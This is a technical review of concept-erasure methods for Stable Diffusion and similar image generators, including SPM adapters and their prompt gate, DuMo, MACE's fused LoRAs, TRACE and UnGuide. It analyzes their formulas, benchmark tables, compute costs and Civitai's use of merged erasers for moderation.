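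A real SPM puts one such pair of vectors on each linear and convolution layer of the U-Net. In many of these layers, x describes part of the emerging image rather than a word of the prompt, so the eraser can respond to the image as well as the prompt. Together, the pairs add about 0.05% to the model's parameters. The file for Stable Diffusion v1.4 is 1.7 MB, according to the documentation in Civitai's copy of the code. Lyu and colleagues tried higher ranks and saw no clear benefit.

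### The erasing loss and its strength

The training objective for the target is close to the one in ESD and LECO. With c_tar for the target and c_sur for the surrogate, the loss is

L_era = E ‖ε(x_t, c_tar; with eraser) − [ε(x_t, c_sur) − η (ε(x_t, c_tar) − ε(x_t, c_sur))]‖²

The frozen model computes everything inside the square brackets. With an empty surrogate and η = 1, this is exactly p1atdev's Van Gogh recipe.

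As in ESD, the constant η sets how far past the surrogate the new prediction should go. At η = 1, the prediction for Snoopy should end up as far beyond the surrogate as it originally lay on the near side. Lyu and colleagues trained Snoopy erasers at four values:

| η | Snoopy CLIP score (lower is better) | Snoopy CLIP error rate, % (higher is better) | Mickey FID (lower is better) | Legislator FID (lower is better) |
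|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.49 | 18.13 | 27.06 | 6.50 |
| 1 | 55.48 | 20.12 | 28.39 | 7.40 |
| 3 | 52.86 | 31.75 | 28.90 | 8.66 |
| 10 | 50.59 | 41.38 | 29.80 | 10.08 |

Raising η from 1 to 10 doubles the error rate and causes fairly little collateral change. The main experiments still use η = 1, a value chosen without a careful search, so their results probably understate how thoroughly an SPM can erase a character.

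At η = 10 the training target lies 5.5 times as far from the original prediction as at η = 1, but the drop in CLIP score from the unedited model's 74.43 grows by only about a quarter. One possible reason is that the second half of the training loss penalizes changes to other concepts.

### Anchoring everything else

Earlier methods protected other concepts by having a language model write prompts, generating pictures from them, and training on those pictures alongside the erasure. Lyu and colleagues object that a few thousand prompts cover very little of what a model can generate, and that making the pictures is slow. It took more than 80 GPU-hours for one method, Selective Amnesia.

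Their own method, latent anchoring, needs no pictures. It draws other concepts c directly from the space of text encodings and penalizes any change that the eraser makes to the model's predictions for them:

L_anc = E ‖ε(x_t, c; with eraser) − ε(x_t, c)‖²

The total loss is L_era + λ L_anc, with λ = 1,000 in most experiments. Each training step uses one example of the target and four anchors. Because v_sig starts at zero, so does the anchoring loss, which rises only as the eraser begins to affect other concepts.

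The anchors are a biased sample. The probability of drawing an encoding c depends on its distance from the target:

P(c) ∝ (1 − |cos(c, c_tar)|)^α

This α is a sampling constant, unrelated to the adapter scale. With α = 1, the paper's setting, an encoding with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the target gets a weight of 0.8, while one with a similarity of 0.9 gets 0.1, so training protects the distant concept eight times as often. At α = 2 the ratio would be 64. The weighting deliberately favors distant concepts because a synonym such as "Mickey Mouse" should disappear along with "Mickey", and anchoring the synonym would work against the erasing loss.

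In the toy layer, anchoring would push the detector towards v_reg = (⅓, −⅓, ⅓). That vector still gives 1 for Snoopy but gives 0 for Mickey and the legislator, so the correction affects only the target. Three inputs are just enough to do this for three concepts. A real text vector has 768 numbers, but the model has learned far more than 768 concepts, so one detector per layer can't score zero on all the others.

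The bias towards distant anchors can harm concepts close to the target. In one of the failure cases Lyu and colleagues report, an eraser for Mickey also damages Minnie. They leave open whether this is a fault, because people may disagree about whether erasing Mickey should also remove the round black ears.

The eraser can be quite precise when the target is narrow. Lyu and colleagues erased single paintings that the model had memorized, then compared images generated before and after using a copy-detection score, which is higher when two images are more alike. After they erased Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, that painting scored 0.04, compared with 0.77 for his *Red Fuji* and 0.99 for Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. After they erased *The Starry Night*, it scored 0.09, while two other Van Goghs scored 0.84 and 0.87. This is stronger evidence of removal than a CLIP score,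 since a copy detector measures almost exactly what matters for a memorized image. However, erasing a single painting is easier than erasing a character, who can appear in any pose or setting.

### The gate

Anchoring reduces the collateral change from each eraser, but the remainders add up when several are loaded. Lyu and colleagues therefore add a gate, which they call facilitated transport. For a prompt p and an eraser for concept c, the program computes a strength γ and multiplies the correction by it:

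y = Wx + γ(p) · (v_reg · x) v_sig

The strength is the larger of two scores. The first is the cosine similarity between the prompt and the concept's name in CLIP's text space. The second is the share of the name's tokens that also appear in the prompt:

γ(p) = max( cos(p, c), |T(c) ∩ T(p)| / |T(c)| )

where T gives the set of tokens in a text.

The second score is needed because the first fails on long prompts. "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh" because the rest of the sentence dilutes the name. On similarity alone, the eraser would run at less than half strength on a prompt it is meant to stop. But both words of the name are in the prompt, so the token score is 1 and the gate opens fully.

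The rule can erase too little or too much. Erasure is weakest when a prompt evokes the target without naming it. If a prompt describes the swirling sky and the village but leaves out the painter, the token score no longer helps, and the eraser's strength depends on the similarity alone. If the tokenizer splits the name into "van" and "gogh", a request for a white delivery van activates the Van Gogh eraser at half strength or more. The formula also has no cut-off, so a prompt with a similarity of 0.2 still gets a fifth of the correction.

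A half-open gate need not ruin a picture, because the anchored detector may still give a low reading. In sample pictures from Lyu and colleagues, a model with an eraser for "Mickey Mouse" still draws an ordinary mouse, although the prompt contains half the target's name. The gate causes a different problem when the model leaves out something in the prompt. In one failure case, the prompt mentioned Mickey but the unedited model didn't draw him. The word still opened the gate, and the eraser altered the picture unnecessarily.

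The strengths also need adjusting for the type of target. For artistic styles, the authors recommend doubling γ. For nudity, they also double γ, raise η to 3, lower λ to 100, and train for 15,000 steps instead of 3,000. An operator using an eraser from the library therefore needs to know its multiplier.

### What protection costs in erasure

To see what anchoring and the gate contribute, Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey with each of them, with both, and with neither.

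| Eraser for Mickey | CLIP score (lower is better) | CLIP error rate, % (higher is better) | Snoopy FID | Dog FID | Legislator FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eraser | 71.94 | 2.50 | – | – | – |
| Neither anchoring nor gate | 45.68 | 78.88 | 103.50 | 37.80 | 60.61 |
| Anchoring only | 53.67 | 35.12 | 50.33 | 16.52 | 27.29 |
| Gate only | 54.06 | 41.12 | 42.25 | 17.69 | 28.34 |
| Both | 63.04 | 13.50 | 31.28 | 7.40 | 10.67 |

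With both protective components, the FID falls by 70% for Snoopy and by 82% for the legislator. Anchoring alone roughly halves the collateral change for all three concepts, near and far, even though it samples distant concepts more often.

Better preservation came with weaker erasure, as measured by CLIP. Without protection, 79% of the pictures scored closer to the empty surrogate than to Mickey. With both components, the figure was 13.5%, so CLIP still classified 692 of 800 pictures as Mickey.

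Lyu and colleagues don't accept that reading and attribute the change in CLIP score to the background. Their explanation is plausible for anchoring, which might well preserve a cartoon setting that CLIP still associates with Mickey.

It does not work for the gate, because every test prompt contains the name "Mickey", so the token score is 1 and the gate should be fully open. A fully open gate multiplies the correction by one, which has no effect. With the same prompts and random seed, the gated and ungated erasers should therefore produce the same pictures of the target, background included. Yet adding the gate lowered the error rate from 78.88% to 41.12% in the erasers without anchoring, and from 35.12% to 13.50% in those with it. Either the code that produced these figures did not follow the published formula, or the ungated runs used a strength above one. The paper does not comment on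 the gap. It shows sample pictures but does not count those in which people can still recognize Mickey, which would show how much erasure was lost.

### The file is not the whole eraser

Anchoring shapes the two vectors during training, so its effects are saved in the file. The gate is separate code that reads each prompt and sets γ before the image is generated, so it runs only in software that includes it.

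The documentation in Civitai's copy of the code describes three ways to generate images with an SPM: a command-line script, a demo notebook, and Stable Diffusion WebUI, a popular interface that can load the SPM file as an ordinary LoRA. It warns that the notebook and the WebUI do not activate the gate, so the eraser affects other concepts more.

A user who loads the bare file gets the "anchoring only" eraser. In the component test on Mickey, this eraser had an FID of 27.29 for the legislator and 16.52 for dogs, compared with 10.67 and 7.40 for the eraser in the main results. Its error rate on Mickey himself was also higher, at 35.12% against 13.50%. The file that people can most easily share and reuse therefore erases more thoroughly but less selectively.

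Merging removes the gate as well. If an operator adds several SPMs together into one file, the result computes

y = Wx + w₁ (v_reg,₁ · x) v_sig,₁ + w₂ (v_reg,₂ · x) v_sig,₂ + …

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on are constants that the operator chose when merging. In the gated version, a prompt about Van Gogh would open one gate and leave the others mostly shut. The merged file applies the same weights to every prompt, and a program can no longer turn the concepts up or down separately. The same happens if the operator fuses the erasers into the model's own weights.

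Civitai, the best-documented user of SPMs, set them up this way. It hosts its members' models and runs many of them on its own servers for people who don't want to install anything. In April 2024 it announced that it was testing SPMs on the site, mainly to stop models from producing sexual images of children. In the announcement, it described the results as promising but gave no figures. In its published instructions, Civitai tells other operators to train one SPM per concept, merge them "just like you would do with multiple LoRAs", and then test and refine the mixture. The configuration files cover Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Pony Diffusion.

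Reuse across many models was slower than the idea suggests. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, collects progress reports from AI companies but doesn't audit them. Civitai told Thorn that it used the merged SPMs only when generating images on its own servers, and models downloaded from the site came without them (Portnoff, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, 2024). A year after the announcement, Civitai had applied its approach to one series of models within the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family and was still testing it on the rest, according to Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025).

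Civitai's article *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) describes SPMs in the past tense, as part of the rule-based moderation that the site had at the start of that year, alongside text patterns covering 18,000 concepts and permutations. That system mostly worked, but every new edge case needed an engineer, and a fix could take days. The site then added image scanning with rules that staff could rewrite within minutes. In the article, Civitai doesn't list SPMs among its current safeguards, but it also doesn't say that it stopped using them. Lyu and colleagues had offered the library of erasers as a quick way to respond to changing rules, but for Civitai, checking finished images against an editable policy was quicker.

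### When reuse saves time

Lyu and colleagues support the case for reuse by comparing computing time, in hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The comparison assumes 20 concepts, five models, and 60 prompts per model. The two closest competitors are ESD and Concept Ablation, which retrains a model to draw a named substitute when prompted for the target. The second column below gives the published totals, and the columns to its right follow from the paper's formulas.

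| Method | 20 concepts on 5 models | One more concept on all 5 | One more model, same 20 concepts | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 70.25 h | 3.5 h | 14 h | 3 |
| Concept Ablation | 40.25 h | 2 h | 8 h | 3 |
| Selective Amnesia | 4,100.25 h | 200 h | 820 h | 3 |
| SPM | 24.5 h | 1.2 h | 0 h | 6 |

The fourth column is central to the argument because it shows that a new checkpoint needs no training. The paper's claimed speed-up of more than 160 times is relative to Selective Amnesia, by far the slowest method. The SPM is 2.9 times as fast as ESD and 1.6 times as fast as Concept Ablation.

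These figures depend heavily on the number of models. One SPM takes 1.2 hours to train, compared with 0.7 for ESD and 0.4 for Concept Ablation, so SPM is the slowest of the three for a single model. Its total training time is lower than ESD's from two models onward, equal to Concept Ablation's at three, and lower than Concept Ablation's from four onward.

They also depend on the small number of pictures in the comparison. Each loaded SPM adds 0.15 seconds to every picture, so 20 of them double the time from three seconds to six. With 60 prompts on five models, there are only 300 pictures, and the extra time comes to 15 minutes. But after about 55,000 pictures across the five models, the extra time cancels out the 46 hours of training that SPM saves over ESD. The 16 hours it saves over Concept Ablation are canceled out after about 19,000. Civitai's members make millions of pictures, and at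 that scale separately loaded SPMs would take more computing time overall than retraining every model. Merging or fusing the erasers avoids most of the delay, but the operator then loses the gate and gets the less selective eraser.

Safe Latent Diffusion takes the least total time in the original comparison and has no training stage. It steers each picture away from unwanted content during generation. The published total is 1.1 hours, although the paper's own formula gives about 0.3. Lyu and colleagues argue that the method takes trial and error to tune and struggles to remove concrete objects without spoiling the picture. The comparison leaves out methods that calculate new weights from a formula, which also don't need a training run for each model.

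The zero in the fourth column also depends on the assumption that an eraser trained on one checkpoint works on the next without retraining or adjustment. If each new model needs its own tests and its own value of γ, the comparison leaves out the hours spent on that work.

### DuMo, a larger plug-in

*DuMo* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also keeps a removable eraser beside a frozen model, but attaches it to the U-Net's skip connections. A U-Net's encoder shrinks the noisy latent step by step to a coarse grid, and its decoder expands it again. Skip connections carry fine-grained information from each level of the encoder directly to the matching level of the decoder. Earlier research had found that these connections mostly affect style and detail, while the main path determines the layout of the picture. An eraser that changes only the skip connections should therefore leave the composition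 of other pictures alone.

DuMo makes a copy of the encoder and trains it with the same erasing loss as ESD, using the empty prompt as the surrogate. The copy reads the same latent and prompt as the original, and the program adds its output S to what the original encoder sends across:

skip = x + M · S

Here x is the original signal and M is a strength. The layers between the copy and the connections start at zero, so an untrained module has no effect, as with a new LoRA. For characters and styles, Han and colleagues train only the copy's cross-attention. For nudity they train the whole copy, because adding clothes to a figure requires changing more than how the model processes the prompt.

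The strength M does a similar job to the gate but doesn't depend on the prompt. The U-Net has 13 skip connections, and the method divides the denoising process into 20 stages, so each eraser has 260 strengths. A second round of training sets them by balancing erasure against a penalty for changing the empty-prompt prediction. For Van Gogh, training set the strengths of the eight shallowest connections to zero. Most of the erasing happened through a single connection in the middle of the network, and in the second quarter of the process, after the layout had largely formed. The learned strengths can be distributed with the module, so DuMo doesn't need a prompt-based rule, although it does need software that can attach it.

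The paper compares the two designs on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The LPIPS figures measure how far pictures changed from the original model's versions.

| Erased concept | Measure | DuMo | SPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | LPIPS on Snoopy (higher is better) | 0.497 | 0.372 |
| Snoopy | Average LPIPS on three other characters (lower is better) | 0.071 | 0.042 |
| Van Gogh | LPIPS on Van Gogh (higher is better) | 0.383 | 0.255 |
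| Van Gogh | LPIPS on other artists (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Nudity | Exposed body parts detected, from 646 originally (lower is better) | 34 | 56 |
| Nudity | FID on everyday captions (lower is better) | 2.06 | 4.42 |

For characters and styles, the SPM disturbs other concepts least and DuMo changes the target more. For nudity, DuMo does better on both. Han and colleagues rank methods by subtracting the LPIPS on other concepts from the LPIPS on the target, and DuMo comes first in every comparison. But a large LPIPS on the target shows only that the picture changed. Snoopy in a new pose against a new background would also score well, so a method can raise its score by changing the rest of the picture as well as by removing the concept.

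DuMo's component test shows the same pattern as the Mickey test. The copied encoder without the learned strengths scored 0.459 on Van Gogh and 0.033 on other artists. Adding the strengths, which are learned in a second round of training, lowered these scores to 0.383 and 0.025. This protected other artists slightly more but noticeably weakened the erasure, so the eraser did worse on the paper's own combined score, which fell from 0.426 to 0.358. Han and colleagues defend the second round with sample pictures in which the scene keeps its structure better.

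DuMo is much less convenient than an SPM for building a library of erasers. Each concept needs its own copy of the encoder, whereas an SPM needs only two vectors per layer. Erasing several concepts means running every copy at each denoising step and adding up the outputs. Han and colleagues tested DuMo only on Stable Diffusion v1.4, so they did not measure whether a module trained there would work on any other checkpoint.

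## Erasure fused into the model's weights

Civitai ran its erasers only on its own servers, so models downloaded from the site came without them. Some developers conclude that a plug-in can't protect a model once other people have a copy, and that the safeguard has to be part of the weights. They fuse the adapter into the model before release, so there is no separate file to leave out.

The first release of Stable Diffusion showed why this might matter. It included a filter that censored sexual images, but the code was public, and Gandikota and colleagues cite a tutorial on removing the filter "in 5 seconds". In the abstract of their 2023 paper on ESD, they claim that erasure in the weights "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". In the body, they call ESD only "difficult to circumvent", though they still describe the edited weights as safe to distribute.

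The ESD experiments mainly measured what the edited models generate from ordinary prompts. Erasing nudity reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts generated from I2P prompts from 796 to 134. The experiments also covered ten object classes, each erased from a separate model. A classifier still recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures on average, and in 54.2% for churches, where ESD sometimes removed the crosses but left the building. Erasure can therefore be incomplete even if it is permanent. Whether it is permanent depends on what people can do with the weights, which these experiments didn't test.

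ESD was designed to erase one concept at a time. In *MACE* (short for "mass concept erasure"), Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out to erase a hundred from the same model. According to the paper, later training can undo earlier edits if a developer fine-tunes the model on one concept after another, and the edits interfere if the developer trains on all of them at once. MACE instead trains a separate LoRA for each concept and combines them all at the end. Lu and colleagues released code that saves the result as a single model, along with several finished checkpoints.

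### Removing the concept from neighbouring words

A prompt can produce a concept even when the word for it has no effect. The text encoder mixes information between words, so in "Bill Clinton in an official photo" the vector for "photo" contains some information about Clinton. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy.

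MACE therefore starts with the neighbouring words, before it trains any adapters. It pairs each prompt with a second one in which a broader phrase replaces the target, such as "a person in an official photo". Let e_f be the vector for "photo" in the first prompt and e_g the vector for "photo" in the second. MACE looks for a new key matrix W′ that gives e_f the key that e_g has in the original model, while changing the keys of other vectors e_p as little as possible:

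min over W′ of Σ ‖W′e_f − We_g‖² + λ₁ Σ ‖W′e_p − We_p‖²

The protected vectors come from captions in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and from any concepts that the developer chooses to protect. The constant λ₁ sets how much protection counts. This is a least-squares problem, so it needs no training. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

W′ = (Σ We_g e_fᵀ + λ₁ Σ We_p e_pᵀ) · (Σ e_f e_fᵀ + λ₁ Σ e_p e_pᵀ)⁻¹

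MACE does the same for the value matrices. It leaves the target's own words out of the calculation at this stage, because changing the key for "Bill" could affect images of everyone else named Bill.

The developer has to choose the replacement phrase. Lu and colleagues used "a person" for celebrities, "art" for artists, and "a person wearing clothes" for nudity. For everyday objects they picked generic scenes at random, such as "forest" for "cat" and "sky" for "dog".

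### One adapter per concept

The next step deals with the target's own words. The original model generates eight pictures of the target, and a segmentation program marks the region M where it appears. MACE adds noise to these pictures, runs the U-Net on them, and reads off the attention maps, which record how much each image location draws on each word. It then trains a LoRA to minimise

L = Σ_i Σ_l ‖A_i,l ⊙ M‖²

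where i runs over the target's tokens, l runs over the layers, and ⊙ multiplies the map and the region entry by entry. The loss falls as locations inside the region take less from the target's name.

MACE's loss only penalises attention to the target, whereas the objective in ESD, LECO and SPMs specifies the noise that the model should predict instead. Because the attention weights at each location sum to one, any attention that "Clinton" loses goes to the other words in the prompt. If those words still carried information about Clinton, the model could keep drawing him, so MACE changes them first.

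Each LoRA has rank 1 and changes both the key and value matrices. Training takes 50 steps, or 120 to erase nudity. A layer's attention map depends on its keys but not its values, so the value matrices get a training signal only through their effect on later layers.

### Training on the later steps

Lu and colleagues argue that changing the model's early denoising predictions for one celebrity named Paul would also affect others with that name. Paul Walker, for example, is on their list of celebrities to erase, and Paul Wesley is on their list to keep. In the early steps, a portrait of either man is a vague outline of a face, and the features that identify him form later.

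They therefore draw most of their training examples from the later, less noisy steps. On the scale from 1000 down to 0, the probability of training at noise level t is

ξ(t) = (1/Z) · [σ(0.05(t − 200)) − σ(0.05(t − 400))]

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The part in square brackets is 0.99 at level 300, 0.5 at levels 200 and 400, and below 0.01 at levels 100 and 500. In a run of 50 evenly spaced steps, the range from 400 to 200 covers roughly steps 30 to 40.

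Users of Concept Sliders switch an adapter on late, whereas a changed key matrix affects every step, because cross-attention keys and values depend only on the text. The schedule influences which change the LoRA learns but not when that change applies. In the paper's experiments, the schedule helped most with long lists of concepts whose names overlap, and only a little otherwise.

### Combining a hundred adapters

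The simplest way to fuse the adapters is a weighted sum whose weights add up to one. With equal weights, each of ten adapters works at a tenth of its strength, and each of a hundred works at a hundredth.

As a toy example of the problem, suppose that a layer outputs a single number, and that each of ten adapters adds a correction of 1 for its own target and nothing for the other nine. A concept that should survive slightly resembles all ten targets, so each adapter also adds 0.3 for that concept.

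| How the adapters are combined | Correction for each target | Correction for the retained concept |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter alone | 1 (its own target only) | 0.3 |
| Weighted sum, each at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Plain sum, each at 1 | 1 | 3 |
| MACE's fusion formula | 1 | 0 |

The weighted sum nearly switches off each eraser, but the ten small corrections add up, so the retained concept changes as much as it would with one adapter at full strength. A plain sum erases all ten targets but gives the retained concept three times the correction meant for a target. According to *Z-Erase* (2026), which describes an eraser for a newer type of image generator, summing can cause this kind of over-erasure. Its method uses a weighted average instead.

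MACE avoids the choice by calculating what each adapter does to its own target, then finding a single matrix W* that reproduces all of those results:

min over W* of Σ_i Σ_e ‖W*e − (W′ + ΔW_i)e‖² + λ₂ Σ ‖W*e_p − We_p‖²

Here ΔW_i is the change made by adapter i, and the inner sum runs over the text vectors e from prompts about concept i. Each concept's vectors are paired only with that concept's adapter, which is applied at full strength, so the adapters don't have to share a fixed total strength. The second part holds the protected vectors to their original outputs. This problem can also be solved directly.

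In the toy example, each of the ten targets has a 1 in its own input position and zeros elsewhere. The retained concept has 0.3 in each of those ten positions and a 1 in an eleventh. The solution applies a correction of 1 to each of the first ten inputs and −3 to the eleventh. Every target still gets its full correction, and the retained concept gets 10 × 0.3 − 3 = 0.

With text vectors of 768 numbers, a matrix can exactly satisfy at most 768 independent requirements of this kind. Erasing a hundred celebrities in several prompts each, protecting another hundred, and preserving the caption vectors may well exceed that limit, in which case the formula can satisfy the requirements only approximately. This may partly explain why MACE's combined score drops noticeably between 10 and 100 concepts. Lu and colleagues expect the decline to be a problem for anyone who wants to erase thousands.

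### The hundred-celebrity test

Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws recognisably, and split them into 100 to erase and 100 to keep. They generated 25 pictures of each celebrity, or 2,500 per group, and ran an automatic celebrity detector on them. MACE reduced recognition of the erased group from 96.48% to 4.31%, or about 108 of the 2,500 pictures. Recognition of the retained group fell from 93.88% to 84.56%.

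The result for the retained group probably overstates how well MACE protects celebrities in general, because MACE was given those hundred names to protect. The paper doesn't report how well the model draws celebrities who were on neither list.

The other methods they tested did poorly on the full list. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which calculates new weights with a formula much like MACE's first step, quickly lost the ability to draw the celebrities it was meant to keep once the list grew beyond ten names. ESD removed the celebrities but often stopped drawing faces at all. Concept Ablation erased too little, though it wasn't designed for long lists.

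The test was also run with parts of MACE missing. The combined score below is the harmonic mean of the percentage of erased celebrities that the detector fails to recognise and the percentage of retained celebrities that it recognises.

| Version | Erased group recognised, % (lower is better) | Retained group recognised, % (higher is better) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.48 | 93.88 | 6.79 |
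| First formula only | 67.79 | 85.05 | 46.72 |
| With LoRAs, fused by weighted sum | 0.08 | 32.16 | 48.66 |
| With LoRAs, fused by formula | 18.70 | 61.78 | 70.21 |
| Same, trained on later steps | 4.31 | 84.56 | 89.78 |

The third row is surprising because the paper argues that a weighted sum weakens erasure, but in this test it produced the most thorough erasure. It instead damaged the retained celebrities, whom the detector no longer recognised in two-thirds of their pictures.

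The adapters may have learned similar corrections, since every target was a famous person in a portrait. An average of a hundred similar corrections is still close to full strength, and it affects every celebrity, including those the developer wants to keep. Alternatively, this run may have used a plain sum instead of the published formula. The paper doesn't say which explanation is right. Either way, the test doesn't show the dilution that the arithmetic predicts for ten unrelated concepts.

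Replacing the weighted sum with the fusion formula nearly doubled recognition of the retained group, but the erased celebrities were also recognized more often. Training on later steps then improved both figures and added 19.6 points to the combined score, almost as much as the 21.6 from the formula. The paper didn't test later-step training with a weighted sum, so it is unclear how much of the formula's advantage would remain.

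Another test suggests that the adapters contribute less to the erasure than the design implies. When the LoRAs changed only the value matrices and trained for a single step, the detector recognised 15.39% of the erased group and 82.37% of the retained group. A LoRA starts with no effect and can hardly change in one step, so most of the erasure in that run probably came from the two formulas, and full training mainly reduced recognition of the erased group from 15% to 4%.

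Training only the value matrices for all 50 steps cut recognition of the erased group to 0.77%, but it also cut recognition of the retained group to 38.65%. Training only the key matrices left recognition at 12.72% for the erased group and 80.54% for the retained group. Training both gave the best compromise between erasure and retention.

### Artists, nudity and objects

For artistic styles, Lu and colleagues again erased a hundred names and protected another hundred. The CLIP scores below compare each picture with its prompt. The version of ESD in the table changes only the cross-attention weights.

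| Method | CLIP score, erased artists (lower is better) | CLIP score, retained artists (higher is better) | FID on everyday captions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.63 | 28.90 | 14.04 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 12.71 |
| UCE | 21.31 | 25.70 | 77.72 |
| ESD | 20.89 | 21.21 | 15.19 |

MACE erased slightly less than the other two but kept the retained artists almost intact. ESD affected the artists it should erase and those it should keep about equally.

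For nudity, MACE reduced the number of exposed body parts detected on I2P from 743 to 111, only slightly better than the 123 from the version of ESD that changes weights outside cross-attention. On everyday captions, MACE also had the lowest CLIP score of any method in this comparison, 29.41 against 31.34 for the original model, so its pictures matched their captions less well. Its FID improved a little, and the authors consider both changes acceptable.

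The object test covered ten common classes, such as cats and trucks, with one class erased per model. On average, CLIP recognised the erased object in 8.49% of pictures, or 10.53% when the prompt used a synonym such as "feline". It recognised the other nine classes in 97.35% of pictures. Each class needed its own setting for λ₁ and λ₂, ranging from 0.1 for trucks to 1,000 for cats, ships and airplanes, so erasing a long and varied list of concepts may take a lot of tuning.

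### Tests by other researchers

Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) found more collateral change in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*. They erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four terms for sexual content from a single model. When they used MACE, classifiers recognised only 6.25% of the erased celebrities and 9.17% of the erased objects, but also only 50.63% of the objects that should have survived. The model also got worse at drawing a generic person as the list of erased celebrities grew.

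Tu and colleagues kept MACE's attention loss and fusion formula, but trained one adapter for each group of related concepts, such as birds. They fixed the matrix A so that its output for the general word "bird" would be close to zero, and trained only B. The adapter should therefore have little effect on that word, whatever B learns. Recognition rose to 65% for retained objects and fell to 4.17% for erased ones. Celebrities were a little harder to remove, with 7.5% still recognisable.

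A prompt that names two erased concepts is a harder test. In *Mosaic*, Ko, Kim and Lee (2026) trained their own LoRA erasers for FLUX.1-dev and combined them in several ways. MACE's fusion formula had a success rate of 29% when the prompt named two characters and 21% when it named a character and an object. EraseAnything, which averages its adapters, had rates of 4% and 3%. These low rates are consistent with averaging, which leaves each of two adapters at half strength. The test used MACE's fusion formula without the method's first step or training schedule, so it may understate what the complete method can do.

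Keeping the adapters separate worked better. Ko and colleagues applied each eraser only to the part of the image where it had an effect, and reached 55% and 34%. This takes about 2.5 times as much computation per image, and whoever runs the model has to keep the adapters loaded.

### TRACE: training the adapters together

MACE trains its adapters separately and resolves conflicts when it fuses them. Carter (2025), in *TRACE*, tries to prevent the conflicts during training.

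TRACE also starts with a formula, but one that changes the target's own word. With e_w for the target's vector and e_u for a neutral one, it adds

ΔW = (We_u − We_w) e_wᵀ / ‖e_w‖²

to each key and value matrix. Multiplying W + ΔW by e_w gives We_u, so the target's word now produces the output of the neutral one. Carter uses the end-of-prompt marker as the neutral vector because it usually represents an "empty" concept. That holds if the marker comes from an empty prompt. In the puppy experiment, the marker came from a prompt about a puppy and carried enough information to produce one.

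The next stage trains one LoRA per concept and concentrates the changes on later denoising steps, as in MACE. All the LoRAs train during the same run, but a prompt about one concept updates only that concept's LoRA. For an extra "integration loss", TRACE loads every LoRA, runs prompts that name two targets, such as "a cat and a dog sitting together", and penalises any sign of either target. This trains the LoRAs to work together, and TRACE merges them into the base model without a second formula like MACE's.

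The drawback is that erasing another concept may require retraining all the adapters together. With MACE, the developer would train one new LoRA and recalculate the two formulas.

TRACE reportedly outperforms MACE, with combined scores of 85.6 against 79.3 for objects and 92.3 against 86.5 for celebrities. Without the integration loss, about 10% of the prompts that named two targets still produced one of them. But there are reasons to doubt these figures. Carter gives the size of I2P as 400 prompts instead of 4,703, describes MACE's training in two contradictory ways, and refers to equations and figures that are missing from the paper. Joint training is a plausible idea, but these results are weak evidence that it beats MACE.

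### What fusing gives up

Everyone who uses a fused model gets the same erasures. The hundred celebrities in the MACE test include Frida Kahlo and Ronald Reagan, and a history teacher who wanted pictures of them could not switch those erasures off. The developer could redo the fusion without them, but only if they had kept the separate adapters. *DyME* (2025) criticises this approach as "static erasure" and warns that interference between concepts may increase. Carter points out that unmerged LoRAs can be switched on and off, but merges them to allow a fair comparison with other methods.

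Fusing also makes the edit harder to reverse. Subtracting BA undoes the fusing of a single ordinary LoRA, but MACE solves a least-squares problem to get its final matrix, which therefore has no separate term for Frida Kahlo to subtract. Someone with the original checkpoint could calculate W* − W, but that difference combines all hundred erasures with the adjustments that protect other concepts. This helps a developer who wants a lasting safeguard, but only to a limited extent if people can still download the original model.

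Finally, a fused edit is specific to one checkpoint. MACE calculates W* from the weights of a particular model, so a developer who wants the same erasures in another model has to repeat the process. Lu and colleagues did this when they erased Donald Trump from a fast version of the Dreamshaper model. A library of SPMs is meant to avoid this repeated training. But anyone who builds a new model from a fused checkpoint starts with the erasures already in place, although further training may weaken them.

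## Erasure applied prompt by prompt by the operator

When a developer fuses erasures into a model, the changed weights affect every picture it makes, whether or not the prompt involves an erased concept. In *UnHype*, Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed update like this also damages concepts close to the target and can't adapt to the rest of the prompt. On this view, the operator should apply the eraser only where a prompt calls for it and use the original weights for everything else.

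The SPM's gate was an early attempt to apply erasure prompt by prompt, but it mostly compares the prompt with the concept's name. Newer gates use the meaning of the whole prompt or the image as it forms.

### Testing what the eraser would change

UnHype has a simpler forerunner, which finds out whether a prompt needs erasing by trying the eraser on it. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *UnGuide*, train an ordinary rank-1 LoRA with the same kind of erasing objective as the SPM, using a surrogate such as "forest" for "cat". During generation, the program runs the model both with and without the LoRA and mixes the two guided predictions:

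ε = w · ε_original + (1 − w) · ε_eraser

The number w sets the strength and can be below zero or above one. Here m is the original model's prediction for the surrogate, and d is the difference that asking for a cat makes. For objects, the training constant η is 2, so a perfectly trained eraser would predict m − 2d for a cat prompt. The mixtures below are the predictions before guidance multiplies the prompt's effect.

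| w | Weight on the eraser | Prediction for a cat prompt |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | m − 5d |
| 0 | 1 | m − 2d (the eraser alone) |
| 1 | 0 | m + d (the original model) |
| 2 | −1 | m + 4d |

In the object experiments, Polowczyk and colleagues set w to −1 for prompts that need erasing and 2 for all others. Besides switching the eraser off, a value of 2 pushes the picture away from what the eraser would have drawn. The researchers intend this correction to keep unrelated pictures faithful and varied.

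To choose between the two values, the program partly denoises several random starting points with the original model. It then measures how far apart the two models' predictions are:

Δ(c) = average of ‖ε_eraser(z_t, c) − ε_original(z_t, c)‖

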